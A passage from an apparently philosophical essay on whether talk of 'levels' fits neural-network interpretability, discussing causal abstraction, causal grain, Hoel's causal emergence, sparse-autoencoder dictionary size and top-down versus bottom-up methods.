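Kästner's epistemic perspectives, which include the background assumptions behind an observation, describe part of this case well. Choosing to track *S* rather than *T* in the three-unit network is like choosing what to measure, and two researchers can choose differently and both be right. Beckers and Halpern also admit that which differences count as inessential is to some extent "in the eye of the beholder" and may depend on the application.

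Researchers have more choices to make when the match is imperfect, as it usually is with a real network. In the method of Geiger and colleagues, they measure the match by choosing a distance between outcomes, a probability for each intervention, and a summary such as the average. An earlier proposal by Beckers and others used the largest error instead. A model that is nearly always right but occasionally very wrong would do well on the average and badly on the largest error. Whether it counts as an abstraction of the network can therefore depend on the measure, even with a fixed translation.

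Once researchers have made these choices, they can't choose the result. In the two-unit network, setting *S* to 9 and preserving *c* gives 12 no matter who does it, and no choice of translation makes *T* recoverable. Similarly, with quasi-levels, which causes matter depends on the question being asked, but where those causes dominate is a fact about the world.

The comparison with ecology fails if any translation between the network and the high-level model is allowed. Squirrels eat acorns whatever question an ecologist asks, but a powerful enough translation can itself perform the computation that a researcher claims to have found in the network. So anyone who reports a high-level model should say which translations they allowed and how well the same procedure does on a network that can't perform the task.

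Robertson and Wilson leave open whether levels of explanation are objective, and they note a warning from Mazviita Chirimuuta, another contributor to their collection, against inferring levels in reality from levels in our models. Causal abstraction can make the levels in our models very precise. A successful test shows that a network behaves as a simpler model predicts under certain interventions, but it gives no reason to think that the network contains a level of larger things that the simpler model describes.

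## Can scale or causal grain single out a best description of a network?

Anyone who gives up levels still has to decide how finely to describe a network. Levels seemed to narrow the choice, because a biologist could pick the level of cells or of organs. Scale and causal grain, which critics propose instead, would also narrow it if some range of scale or some causal grain were best for describing a network.

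### What scale means in a network

Physical size is no help here. A network gives the same answers whether one chip holds its weights or a hundred chips do. In machine learning, "scale" usually means the total number of weights, which orders whole networks but not their parts. To order the parts, we could count the weights in each one, the dimensions of the residual stream it can write to, or the layers it spans. In GPT-2 small, these measures disagree (the counts leave out biases):

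| Item | Weights | Dimensions it can write to | Layers it spans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding matrix | 38.6 million | 768 | None |
| MLP block | 4.7 million | 768 | One |
| Attention head | 197,000 | 64 | One |
| Neuron in an MLP block | 1,536 | 1 | One |
| Feature in the residual stream | None of its own | 1 | One or many |

The embedding matrix has more than five times as many weights as a whole layer, but it comes before the first layer. A feature has as few dimensions as a neuron but can persist through more layers than anything else in the table.

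Knowing that two parts of a network are the same size also tells us little about them. The embedding matrix rows for any 256 tokens have exactly as many weights as an attention head, but their function is very different. By contrast, an ecologist who knows an animal's size can at least guess what it eats and competes with.

Scale is useful in ecology partly because organisms have to travel to affect each other. In a transformer, every block reads from the same residual stream, so there is hardly any distance to cross. Depth is the nearest equivalent, but it gives only an order of processing, not the ranges in which certain causes dominate that a quasi-level would give.

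Interpretability researchers also use a scale that belongs to their instruments, the dictionary size of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a small network trained to rebuild a layer's activity as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, called a dictionary. Each direction is a candidate feature. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that researchers choose the size of the dictionary and that nobody knows how many features the network has. Dictionary size therefore reflects the resolution of the SAE more than the number of features in the network.

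#### Atoms, brains and galaxies

*The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) looked for structure at three scales among the directions that SAEs find. At the smallest, "atomic" scale, some directions form parallelograms or trapezoids. In the best-known case, the step from "man" to "woman" matches the step from "king" to "queen". These shapes can be hard to see until researchers remove directions unrelated to the meaning. At the middle, "brain" scale, features for mathematics and code sit together in a "lobe". At the largest, "galaxy" scale, the cloud of directions varies more along some axes than others, and this variation falls off as a power law, most steeply in the middle layers.

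The paper's three "levels" are three scales: a handful of directions, a region of the cloud and the whole cloud. Because the paper looked for a different kind of pattern at each scale, its results don't show whether there is less structure between those scales. It also doesn't explain why the structure forms.

Later work, such as *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), concerns groups of features that vary together continuously and form a single geometric object. For example, Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that dictionary entries for the days of the week in GPT-2 form a cycle. If a concept is continuous, a dictionary has to cover it in pieces, and a larger dictionary can use smaller pieces. The number of pieces would depend at least partly on the dictionary.

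### Causal grain

Scale orders things by a quantity such as size. Causal grain is how finely the variables in a causal claim divide up a system's possible states. The term comes from philosophers of causation, who often use it as an alternative to "level". *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher-level causation and explanation* (Gebharter 2023) describes how Pocheville and others use information theory to choose the best "level (or grain)" of description. *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* calls the choice of variables "the grain problem". For example, people usually say that smoking causes lung cancer, but they could make a narrower claim about smoking at least 100,000 cigarettes.

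A variable's grain is independent of the size of what it describes. For example, whether a single neuron is active is a coarse variable about a small part of the network, and the exact activity of every neuron is a fine-grained variable about the whole network.

Suppose a footbridge can carry 10 tonnes and collapses under a 14-tonne truck. It is true that the bridge collapsed because the truck weighed 14 tonnes, but this describes the cause at too fine a grain, since a 12-tonne truck would also have brought it down. Philosophers call a cause proportional to its effect when we describe it in about as much detail as the effect depends on.

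Woodward (2018) adds the idea of conditional irrelevance in *Explanatory Autonomy*. A detail is conditionally irrelevant to an effect if changing it makes no further difference to that effect once we have fixed some coarser variable. *Autonomy generalised*, which builds on Woodward's account, stresses that the detail still matters when we haven't fixed the coarser variable.

Suppose a unit in a network has an activation between 0 and 10, and its only effect is to turn on a switch when the activation is above 5. Changing the activation from 3 to 9 turns the switch on, so the exact value is relevant. But once we know the activation is above 5, whether it is 6 or 9 makes no difference to the switch.

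Now suppose that the output also grows with the activation, by adding a tenth of it to the value of the switch.

| Activation | Above 5? | Output, switch only | Output, switch plus a tenth of the activation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | No | 0 | 0.3 |
| 4 | No | 0 | 0.4 |
| 6 | Yes | 1 | 1.6 |
| 9 | Yes | 1 | 1.9 |

In the last column, the exact activation makes a difference even after we have fixed "above 5", so we need it to explain the exact output. The coarser variable is enough to explain why the output is above 1, because this happens exactly when the activation is above 5. The right grain for the cause therefore depends on the grain of the effect we ask about, although where the threshold lies doesn't depend on us.

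Real units often combine the two cases. A common type, the ReLU, outputs zero for any negative input and passes positive inputs on unchanged. Changing the input from −1 to −3 makes no difference to the output, but changing it from 1 to 3 does. *Autonomy generalised* allows for this, since on its account some lower-level details can matter while others don't.

#### Many effects, many grains

Conditional irrelevance can pick out a best grain for one effect, but most units in a network have many effects. Suppose one later head responds when a unit's activation is above 5 and another responds when it is above 7. We can explain each head with a two-valued variable split at its own threshold, but to explain both we need three ranges: up to 5, between 5 and 7, and above 7. With enough heads and enough different thresholds, the variable would have to be nearly as fine-grained as the exact activation.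 Since all later blocks read the residual stream, a coarse variable that works for one block may leave out information that another uses.

Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, argues that the usual criteria fail even for a single effect because they lead to explanations that are either too detailed or so general that they are nearly empty. The second kind is easy to construct for a network. For example, we could define the cause as "the earlier layers are in some state that makes the model answer Mary". Once we fix this variable, no further detail about the earlier layers affects whether the model says "Mary", so the variable passes the test perfectly but explains almost nothing. Causal abstraction had a similar problem with unrestricted translations.

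Woodward reformulates proportionality to avoid problems with earlier versions. He also treats it as one of several features that make a true causal claim more useful. Another is stability, which is roughly how well the claim holds up when circumstances change. His account lets us reject some empty variables, but we then have to weigh the features against each other. For example, a claim that uses a more proportional variable might hold for fewer kinds of sentence.

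Some philosophers think that the choice must also depend on who is asking. Kinney (2019) argues in *On the explanatory depth and pragmatic value of coarse-grained, probabilistic, causal explanations* that a more proportional explanation isn't always a deeper one when causes only make their effects more likely. *The problem of granularity for scientific explanation* measures the value of detail by how much it would help a particular person make a particular decision. An engineer deciding only whether to block an answer may gain nothing from knowing that an activation is 9 rather than 6, while one who wants to adjust the activation by a fixed amount may need the exact value. This rule is workable, but the best grain varies with the decision, so the rule doesn't give a single best grain for the network.

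### Can information theory find the best grain?

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has made the most exact attempt to find a best grain that doesn't depend on anyone's question. Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, uses a measure called effective information. We set a system to each of its *N* possible states equally often and see how much the choice of state tells us about what happens next:

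EI = (1/*N*) Σ*i* Σ*j* *p*(*j* | *i*) · log₂ [*p*(*j* | *i*) / *p*(*j*)]

Here *p*(*j* | *i*) is the chance that state *i* leads to state *j*, and *p*(*j*) is the average of that chance over all starting states. The score is high if each state reliably leads to a result of its own, and low if results are random or many states lead to the same result.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, give an example with four states. From states 1, 2 and 3, the system moves at random to one of those three. From state 4, it stays in state 4. Averaged over all starting states, each state comes next a quarter of the time. The calculation is then:

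- States 1, 2 and 3 each contribute log₂[(1/3)/(1/4)] = 0.415 bits.
- State 4 contributes log₂[1/(1/4)] = 2 bits.
- The average is (3 × 0.415 + 2)/4 = 0.81 bits.

If we merge the first three states into one, the new system has two states, and each leads only to itself. Each contributes log₂[1/(1/2)] = 1 bit, so the effective information is 1 bit. The coarser description scores higher, which Hoel calls causal emergence. He proposed searching all possible ways of merging states for the one with the highest score, which would be the best grain.

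#### Where the gain comes from

In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects that the comparison is unfair because trying each merged state equally often isn't the same as trying each detailed state equally often. We start in state 4 half the time in the merged description, but only a quarter of the time in the detailed one.

To make the comparison fair, we can start the detailed model in state 4 half the time and in each of the other states a sixth of the time. States 1, 2 and 3 then contribute log₂[(1/3)/(1/6)] = 1 bit each, and state 4 contributes log₂[1/(1/2)] = 1 bit, so the detailed model also scores 1 bit. We can also do the reverse and give the merged model the detailed model's original starting chances, three quarters for states 1 to 3 combined and one quarter for state 4.

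| | Each of the four states equally often | Each of the two groups equally often |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detailed model | 0.81 bits | 1 bit |
| Merged model | 0.81 bits | 1 bit |

Within each column, the two models score the same. The supposed gain comes from comparing the top left of the table with the bottom right. Aaronson adds a general reason: anyone who knows the detailed state can work out the merged one, so they never know less about the future than someone who knows only the merged state.

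Hoel, in *a primer on causal emergence*, replies that we would then have to count the atoms in a light switch to find out how strongly it controls a bulb, since "up" and "down" might correspond to different numbers of detailed states. He also objects to giving the detailed model the coarse model's starting probabilities, because this treats the detailed model as if it were the coarse one. He maintains that causal descriptions can be ranked and that one is best.

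Hoel is right that an experimenter has good reason to try "up" and "down" equally often. But someone with the detailed model can run the same experiment by choosing one of the "up" states half the time and one of the "down" states the other half. The score shows which experiment is more informative, so it doesn't show that the coarse description contains something the detailed one lacks.

The same difficulty arises for the unit with a switch at 5. If the activation can range from 0 to 10, the exact value and the variable "above 5" both score 1 bit. If we extend the range to 20 and keep the switch at 5, three quarters of the values turn the switch on. The exact value then scores 0.81 bits, while the coarse variable still scores 1. The network responds to each value as before, and only our choice of range has changed. For real activations, a researcher would also have to choose a range, and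 many of the activation patterns within it might never occur when the network processes text.

Merging states that behave differently can also raise effective information. Suppose that state 1 leads to states 1, 2 and 3 with chances of 45, 45 and 10 percent, that state 2 leads to state 1 or 2 with equal chances, and that state 3 always leads to itself. The detailed model scores 0.79 bits, and merging states 1 and 2 raises the score to 0.85. But the chance that the merged state leads to state 3 is 10 percent if the system is in state 1, and zero if it is in state 2. Hoel's method gives the average, 5 percent, which is wrong for both. By Woodward's criterion, we shouldn't merge these states to explain how the system reaches state 3, because whether it is in state 1 or state 2 still affects its chance of getting there.

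#### Hoel's revision

In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel (2025) acknowledges that the original theory assumed all starting states were equally likely and that it identified only one scale, ignoring those in between. He now thinks a system is best described by all the scales that add to its causal workings. The new score is determinism (how predictable each state's effects are) plus specificity (how little the effects of different states overlap), minus 1. Hoel merges states in successive steps and credits each step with whatever it adds to the score.

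In the chain with four states, the detailed model scores 0.41. Merging states 1 and 2 raises the score to 0.58, and merging state 3 with them raises it to 1. The three scales therefore contribute 0.41, 0.17 and 0.42. Hoel also measures how evenly the gains are spread over the steps and calls this measure emergent complexity. He compares two systems with eight states each, which he made as similar as he could except that only one has structure at intermediate scales. That system has an emergent complexity of 2.07 bits, and the other has 1.67.

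The contribution of 0.17 shows a problem with the revised method. States 1, 2 and 3 behave identically, so we could just as well have merged 2 and 3 first, or 1 and 3. The middle scale on the path therefore reflects our merging order as much as anything in the system. Hoel lists relying on a single path as a limitation and suggests ways to combine paths.

He argues that the new theory no longer needs equal starting chances to detect causal emergence, although he still recommends them. It can still pick out a single scale by taking the highest score with the least merging, but he no longer claims that this scale captures everything about a system's causes.

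The method would also be hard to apply to a neural network. There are 4,140 ways to group eight states, and a layer of just 20 on-off units has more than a million states, though Hoel discusses shortcuts that avoid a full search. A network's computation from text to next-token probabilities also normally involves no randomness, so merging states could help only where several of them have the same effects.

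The neural networks that Yuan and colleagues describe are mostly used to study other systems. One, the Neural Information Squeezer, learns to compress data into coarse variables. Its developers tested a later version, which directly maximizes effective information, on simulated data and brain recordings. Yuan and colleagues also discuss whether the same measure could help networks handle unfamiliar data. Neither use requires knowing the best grain at which to describe the network itself.

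### How large should the dictionary be?

SAEs provide more direct evidence about networks, because researchers can train dictionaries of many sizes on the same activity and compare them. Training rewards a dictionary for two things, accurate reconstruction and using few entries at a time:

loss = reconstruction error + λ × penalty for active entries

The researcher chooses λ, and therefore the sparsity, as well as the dictionary's size. Bricken and colleagues had suggested that a large enough dictionary might contain the network's true features. They had also noticed feature splitting, in which one broad entry in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. An entry for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into three, one each for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text.

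Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested the suggestion in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if the set is unique and complete and its units are atomic, meaning they don't break down into smaller ones. They trained eight SAEs on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, all with the same sparsity penalty, and used two existing SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 2B.

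To test whether a smaller dictionary was complete, they added entries to it from a larger one. If the reconstruction improved, the entry carried information that the smaller dictionary had missed. If it got worse, the smaller dictionary already had that information, and the reconstruction now included it twice. Of the 1,536 entries in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 in the smallest. One of these 657 responded to the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smaller dictionary's error rose by 0.59, compared with 0.29 for the larger one.

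Testing every combination of entries would have taken too long, so Leask and colleagues sorted entries by how closely their directions matched. An entry counted as new if its best match scored below 0.7 in GPT-2, or below 0.4 in Gemma. They chose these cut-offs after exploring the data, so the line between new and familiar entries itself divides a continuous range of similarity.

To test whether entries could be broken down further, they trained a second SAE on the directions of the 49,152 entries in one of the large dictionaries. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 entries and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. An entry for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for scientists, famous people, German things and astronomy, among others. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini was then given descriptions of the pieces and had to choose the original entry from five candidates. It was right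 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

The evidence that smaller dictionaries are incomplete is strong, but the evidence that entries aren't atomic is weaker. The meta-SAE accounted for only 55 percent of the variation in the directions, so it missed much of what distinguishes one entry from another. The pieces it found for Einstein also included electricity and words that start with a capital E, which look as much like associations with the name as parts of a concept. A direction can be written as a sum of others without those others being its components.

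Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives a unique and complete dictionary of atomic features, and they advise researchers to try several sizes and use what suits the task. Their figures for GPT-2 show no obvious place to stop:

| Dictionary size | Reconstruction error | Average number of active entries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 768 | 2.72 | 35.2 |
| 1,536 | 2.22 | 39.5 |
| 3,072 | 1.89 | 42.4 |
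| 6,144 | 1.63 | 43.8 |
| 12,288 | 1.46 | 43.9 |
| 24,576 | 1.33 | 42.9 |
| 49,152 | 1.21 | 42.4 |
| 98,304 | 1.14 | 43.9 |

Each doubling of the dictionary size reduces the error by less than the one before, with no sudden change. Researchers also want dictionary entries to have particular causal effects, but *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* cites studies in which SAE entries lacked the intended effects. An entry can help rebuild a layer's activity without later layers using it, so choosing a dictionary size isn't the same as choosing a causal grain.

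#### Why features split

Some splitting may come from the sparsity penalty used to train SAEs. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries can describe any coloured shape with two active at a time. A dictionary with nine entries can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", so only one needs to be active. The penalty therefore favours combining features in the larger dictionary, even if the network represents them separately.

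*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives a more general explanation. It shows that the entries in an optimal dictionary must be able to switch off separately, and that entries are stable when switching one off doesn't restrict the others. A feature for birds and a feature for sparrows don't meet this condition, since a text about sparrows is also about birds. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports that earlier studies with artificial data generally agree. In those studies, ordinary SAEs recovered the known features under favourable conditions, but showed splitting and absorption when some features were special cases of others. In absorption, a general entry stops responding to cases that a narrower entry covers.

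How much features split also depends on the design of the SAE. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes an SAE that learns which features fall under which, and compares it with Matryoshka SAEs, which have to reconstruct the network's activity at several dictionary sizes at once. With about 6,000 dictionary entries, the tree design did better on measures of splitting and absorption, but with about 49,000 the two performed about equally well. Since different SAEs can split features by different amounts in the same network, a split alone isn't good evidence that the network has a finer level.

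#### Evidence for atoms

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against assuming that an SAE reveals "the" unique set of features. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that a unique set may still exist, and that SAEs of different sizes reveal different amounts of it.

They assume that each text's representation is a sum of at most *K* out of *M* features. They prove that if the features occur in enough combinations and strengths, no other dictionary can describe every text exactly with fewer than *K* active entries. A dictionary with fewer than *M* entries would sometimes need at least 2*K* active entries. The nine coloured shapes don't contradict this. An entry for "blue square" gives an exact description only if the colour and the shape always occur in the same proportion, and the proof assumes their strengths can vary separately.

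Peng and colleagues give the informal example of a person who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, this person would need a second word meaning "no sidewalk", so they might as well have had separate words for trees and sidewalks. Peng and colleagues conclude that even a small dictionary should contain the most common atomic features, and a larger one should keep them and add rarer ones.

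They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. About 70 percent of the features in dictionaries of about 4,000 entries had matches in all five larger sizes. They also trained SAEs on five collections of text, and any two of these SAEs shared 26 to 59 percent of their features. Principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, mostly gave no overlap and never more than 15 percent.

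The theory also predicts that a broad feature which disappears as the dictionary grows should return when it grows further. Peng and colleagues found this pattern in some features for prefixes, places and species, which were easier to find in small and large dictionaries than in medium-sized ones. They suggest that the wrong sparsity setting can make an SAE combine atoms into "molecules".

This is the best evidence so far that SAE features aren't just products of the chosen dictionary size. It doesn't overturn the findings about GPT-2, because the two teams studied different kinds of models and Leask and colleagues kept the sparsity penalty fixed. About 30 percent of the features in the dictionaries of 4,000 entries also lacked a match in at least one larger size. Some of this may be noise, since SAEs that differ only in their random starting point also learn different features. A useful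 next test would be to vary the sparsity penalty along with the dictionary size at layer 8 of GPT-2 and see whether the combined entries split into separate ones.

#### Peaks or a continuum?

If networks had peaks of the kind Wimsatt expected in nature, some dictionary sizes should work clearly better than those on either side. Neither study found this. In GPT-2, the error fell smoothly across the whole range. In the embedding models, features at every level of the three hierarchies were easiest to find with about 65,000 or 131,000 entries, the two largest sizes tested. If Peng and colleagues are right about sparsity, the dip at middling sizes, which resembles a valley between two peaks, is an artifact of the method.

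Their theory would also lead us to expect a smooth curve if features range gradually from very common to very rare. Each increase in size would then add some real features of the network, and the researcher would choose where to stop based on how many rare ones the task requires.

If such a complete dictionary exists, we would have good reason to consider it the best description of what a layer represents. But it would contain both "bird" and "sparrow", so its entries wouldn't all have the same grain. It would stand out because it describes every text exactly with few entries, which depends on sparsity and not on the size of the features.

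## What would interpretability lose by giving up talk of levels?

If no single scale or causal grain is best for describing a network, researchers have to specify which parts they studied and how much detail they kept. They often use "level" for both. If the word does more than that, their sentences should lose some of their meaning when we rewrite them without it. Eronen, who lists clarifying scientists' usage among his four goals for a theory of levels, tried this on a neuroscience textbook. We can try it on recent papers about neural networks.

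### Five sentences rewritten

Some sentences would lose nothing if they were reworded without "level". *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) refers to "patching at the level of individual neurons". Activation patching means replacing part of a network's activity with activity from another run, so the phrase means replacing the activity of single neurons. This rewording also avoids suggesting a "neuron level" below a level of features, which would fit poorly with the paper's treatment of a neuron as one direction among the many that an experimenter could patch.

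Holtzman and Tan write that prompting and mechanistic interpretability are both forms of causal intervention, "just at different levels of the system". Without the word "levels", we can say that prompting changes the text a network receives, and interpretability researchers change the activity inside it. A new prompt affects the answer by changing that activity, so it comes earlier in the same causal chain, rather than acting in a different layer of the system as the quotation suggests. Holtzman and Tan also point out that people describe prompts in ordinary language and activity geometrically, in terms of directions and circuits. That difference is real, and we can state it as a difference in vocabulary.

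*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) concludes that "component-level circuits are too coarse to isolate task-specific mechanisms", whereas circuits of neurons are more task-specific but less consistent across examples. The study extracted circuits for 1,000 examples across six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice questions, once using attention heads and MLP blocks as the units and once using single MLP neurons. The circuits of heads and blocks were similar across examples, but also across tasks, because they contained mostly the same MLP blocks. With neurons, removing a task's own circuit did far more damage than removing another task's, but the neurons that recurred across examples of a task made up only a small fraction of each example's circuit.

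"Coarse" and "fine-grained" here describe the size of the units, and restating the results in terms of size loses only the hint that units of some middle size would do better. That loss seems harmless, since the study found preliminary evidence that circuits of features don't have both properties either. The contrast could also come partly from how much of the model each circuit covers. Circuits for two tasks that each used a random half of the blocks would share half their blocks, while circuits that each used a random hundredth of the neurons would share about 1 percent of their neurons.

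Other sentences lose a ranking when they are rewritten without talk of levels. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, survey work on neurons, features and circuits, and then write, "One level up in complexity are population-level analyses". These analyses describe the joint activity of many units. But a circuit also involves many units and can extend over more layers than the population does, so it isn't clear in what sense populations are one level above circuits. The rewritten sentence would state only that other researchers study joint activity.

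Hu and colleagues also write that an explanation may "remain stable and generalize at a higher level of computation" while its components change. In their first example, circuits in different models followed similar algorithms even though different components carried them out, so the "higher level" is a more abstract description. In their second, separately trained SAEs found different features that occupied the same subspaces, so the "higher level" is a larger region of the same space, which contains the directions of the individual features. Anyone rewriting the claim without the word "level" has to treat the two cases separately.

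It also makes clear that some of this stability is guaranteed. If a less detailed description follows from a more detailed one, it is true of every network that fits the detailed one. For example, "some of the heads find the name" will be true of many models, but a stable description like this is informative only if it still rules something out.

### Is a lower-level account safer to rely on?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) reject the common belief that knowing exactly which neurons and circuits produced a behaviour would let researchers reliably control it. Barez and colleagues, in a survey more sympathetic to the field, also find a clear gap between explaining a mechanism and guaranteeing that a model is safe. One reason is that an analysis may find one route by which a model produces an answer, such as an MLP block that retrieves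 facts about Paris, and miss the others. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) cite research on a GPT model in which finding a component that carried a fact did not mean researchers could edit the fact by changing that component.

The belief that more detailed descriptions are more certain is more tempting for networks than for animals, because the most detailed description of a network is certain. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out that researchers know every weight exactly and can repeat any experiment perfectly, yet still don't understand the system. Claims about what a neuron or an attention head does need their own evidence, as Potochnik and McGill said of theories about the parts of an ecosystem.

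Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that it may be difficult or even impossible to turn explanations with little abstraction into more abstract ones. They compare this with the question of whether the laws of thermodynamics follow from particle physics. They think this limit can be overcome, and causal abstraction suggests that the difficulty lies in finding which variables to drop or merge. Once we know that, we can derive the simpler model from the detailed one and test it. But the number of possibilities is enormous, and even a perfect list of the weights doesn't make the search short.

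The idea that safety requires detail is partly right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that guarantees about a critical system may need a highly precise explanation, while a rougher one may be enough for monitoring or steering a model. But an explanation's precision doesn't depend on the size of the thing it explains. We can have a rough account of one neuron, or precise limits on how a whole network will behave.

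The opposite inference, from "higher-level" to "sufficient", is no safer. Hendrycks and Hiscott say that studying a complex system at a higher level is often enough, and that detailed inspection at a lower level can be "unnecessary or even misleading". Sometimes it is, but *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) describes a case where lower-level inspection helped. The image model CLIP classified an apple as a phone if someone stuck a "phone" label on it. Ordinary reliability tests wouldn't have predicted this. Researchers who looked inside the model found neurons that responded both to pictures and to written words, which explained the mistake. Kästner and Crook call them "high-level neurons", but they are high-level only in what they respond to, since a single neuron is one of the smallest parts of a network.

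### Do causes stay within a level?

Interpretability researchers often change small parts of a network to see what happens to something larger. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a circuit of about a hundred MLP neurons was enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. In another task, the model had to name the capital of a given city's state. Small sets of neurons mapped the city to its state, and the researchers could change the model's answer by adjusting them.

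Neurons in a network's earlier layers cause its answer in the ordinary sense, because the probabilities that come out of the last layer are distinct from those neurons. Someone who thinks that causes act only within a level could deny this by saying that the answer belongs to the whole mechanism and that the neurons only help to constitute it. Eronen's narrower rule, that a mechanism and its own components don't cause each other, allows the neurons to cause the answer.

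The narrower rule also prevents counting the same cause twice. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* describes patching many larger units as a form of patching neurons. If replacing a whole layer's activity changes the network's answer, the layer is not a cause in addition to its neurons.

We also can't expect the effects of the parts to add up to the effect of the whole. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) finds that the quantity activation patching estimates, which is supposed to be the effect that passes through a single component, also includes interaction effects. These measure how much the component's effect depends on the states of other components. Suppose a later head responds if either unit A or unit B is active. Switching off A does nothing while B is active but stops the response if B is already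 off, so we can't report A's effect without saying whether B is active.

Hu and colleagues describe a similar case in mice. A region on each side of the brain prepares an upcoming movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity didn't recover before the animal had to move. Each side could apparently restore the other, which no experiment on one side alone could have shown.

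Moving up a level and treating A and B as one unit handles the interaction between those two, but the pair may interact with a third unit in the same way. Vaidvanathan and colleagues say that changing the unit of analysis can fail in predictable ways, and they recommend using the interactions as evidence about how the network works. Moving to a higher level would avoid interactions only if the larger units were independent of one another, and researchers have to test that in each case.

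### Is one level the right one?

Williams and colleagues find this assumption in phrases from surveys of the field, such as "the true, disentangled features" and "carving neural networks at their joints". Hendrycks and Hiscott also think that one level is best, but choose a different one. They quote the physicist Murray Gell-Mann's advice to work at the level with the most invariances, and conclude that interpretability should be top-down. They say that meteorologists don't follow single molecules and that psychologists seldom explain behaviour neuron by neuron.

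They prefer representation engineering, which treats patterns of activity across many neurons as its main units. They say it has already helped make models more honest and harder to attack, although Hendrycks is reporting on methods that he and his colleagues use. By contrast, they think the bottom-up approach, which starts with neurons and circuits, has produced poor results for more than a decade. For example, one study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, took months to find a group of components involved in one task, and those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Google DeepMind gave SAEs lower priority in 2025 after the SAEs did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

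These are complaints about results, and they would count against the bottom-up approach whatever we thought about levels. The analogies with weather and psychology are weaker. Molecules are far smaller than storms, but an SAE feature and a direction found by representation engineering can be the same size, since each can be a pattern across all the neurons in a layer. They differ in how researchers find them. In top-down work, researchers start with a concept such as honesty and look for activity that corresponds to it, whereas with an SAE they start with the activity and then try to work out what each direction means.

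Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that a short explanation can't capture a model whose weights take up terabytes, because it has to leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones. This is a serious problem, but it applies at least as much to top-down work, since "the model represents honesty along this direction" is also a very short description of a very large model. They observe that models often behave much the same after losing whole layers. This is a good reason not to identify a behaviour with one layer, but it doesn't show that patterns across neurons are the right units, because removing a layer also removes any pattern within it.

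*SAE vs. RepE*, a forum post written in reply, asks why the two approaches can't both be useful and cites demonstrations in which researchers changed a model's output by strengthening particular features. One commenter was less impressed by a demonstration in which researchers replaced Texas with China by multiplying the Texas features by −2 and the China features by 8. The commenter argued that if the SAE had separated the features cleanly, setting the Texas features to zero should have been enough. Evidence of this kind could settle how useful SAEs are, and it doesn't depend on which approach is "higher".

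Kästner and Crook count representation engineering as mechanistic interpretability, since it also looks for functional patterns inside trained models. Williams and colleagues reject the charge that mechanistic interpretability is reductionist, because a mechanistic approach needn't treat lower-level mechanisms as more important or more real. This answers the philosophical charge well, but it doesn't help a method that performs badly.

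Neither a top-down nor a bottom-up approach leads to a unique account of a network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) cites a recent result that one algorithm can match many circuits and one circuit can match many algorithms. Vilas and colleagues point out that bottom-up researchers still make assumptions when they choose which components to examine, which behaviours to record and which small tasks to start with. They draw a lesson from neuroscience, where some researchers hoped a complete map of the brain's connections would reveal how it thinks, and were disappointed.

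Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that we can interpret a neural network only "at a given scale of precision". They add that we must also choose how to measure precision. On this view, asking for the right level means asking how precise an explanation should be, and the answer depends on what the explanation is for.

### Do findings carry over within a level?

Interpretability researchers have made opposite generalizations about "the neuron level". According to Vilas and colleagues, some assumed from earlier findings that single neurons would hold representations people can understand. After the work on superposition, many concluded the opposite. Arora and colleagues show that the second generalization also goes too far. They traced circuits through MLP neurons and found that the neurons were as sparse a set of units as SAE features, and that small groups of them had recognizable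 functions.

Neurons of the same type share a size and a formula, but neither determines what a particular neuron has learned to do. A finding may not even hold for the same neuron on a different set of texts. Hendrycks and Hiscott mention a 2021 study of BERT, an earlier language model, in which the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron seemed to follow a clear pattern. In another dataset, the sentences that most strongly activated it were of a completely different kind.

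*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) resists this inference by sorting claims by the evidence they need. It uses the "causal ladder", whose three steps are observing a correlation, intervening, and saying what would have happened in a particular case. One of its examples is head 9.6 in the name-finding circuit of GPT-2 small. If patching the head changes the answer, the head contributes to the task under that intervention. Researchers often claim more than this, but the experiment doesn't show what other heads do, or even what head 9.6 does on other tasks.

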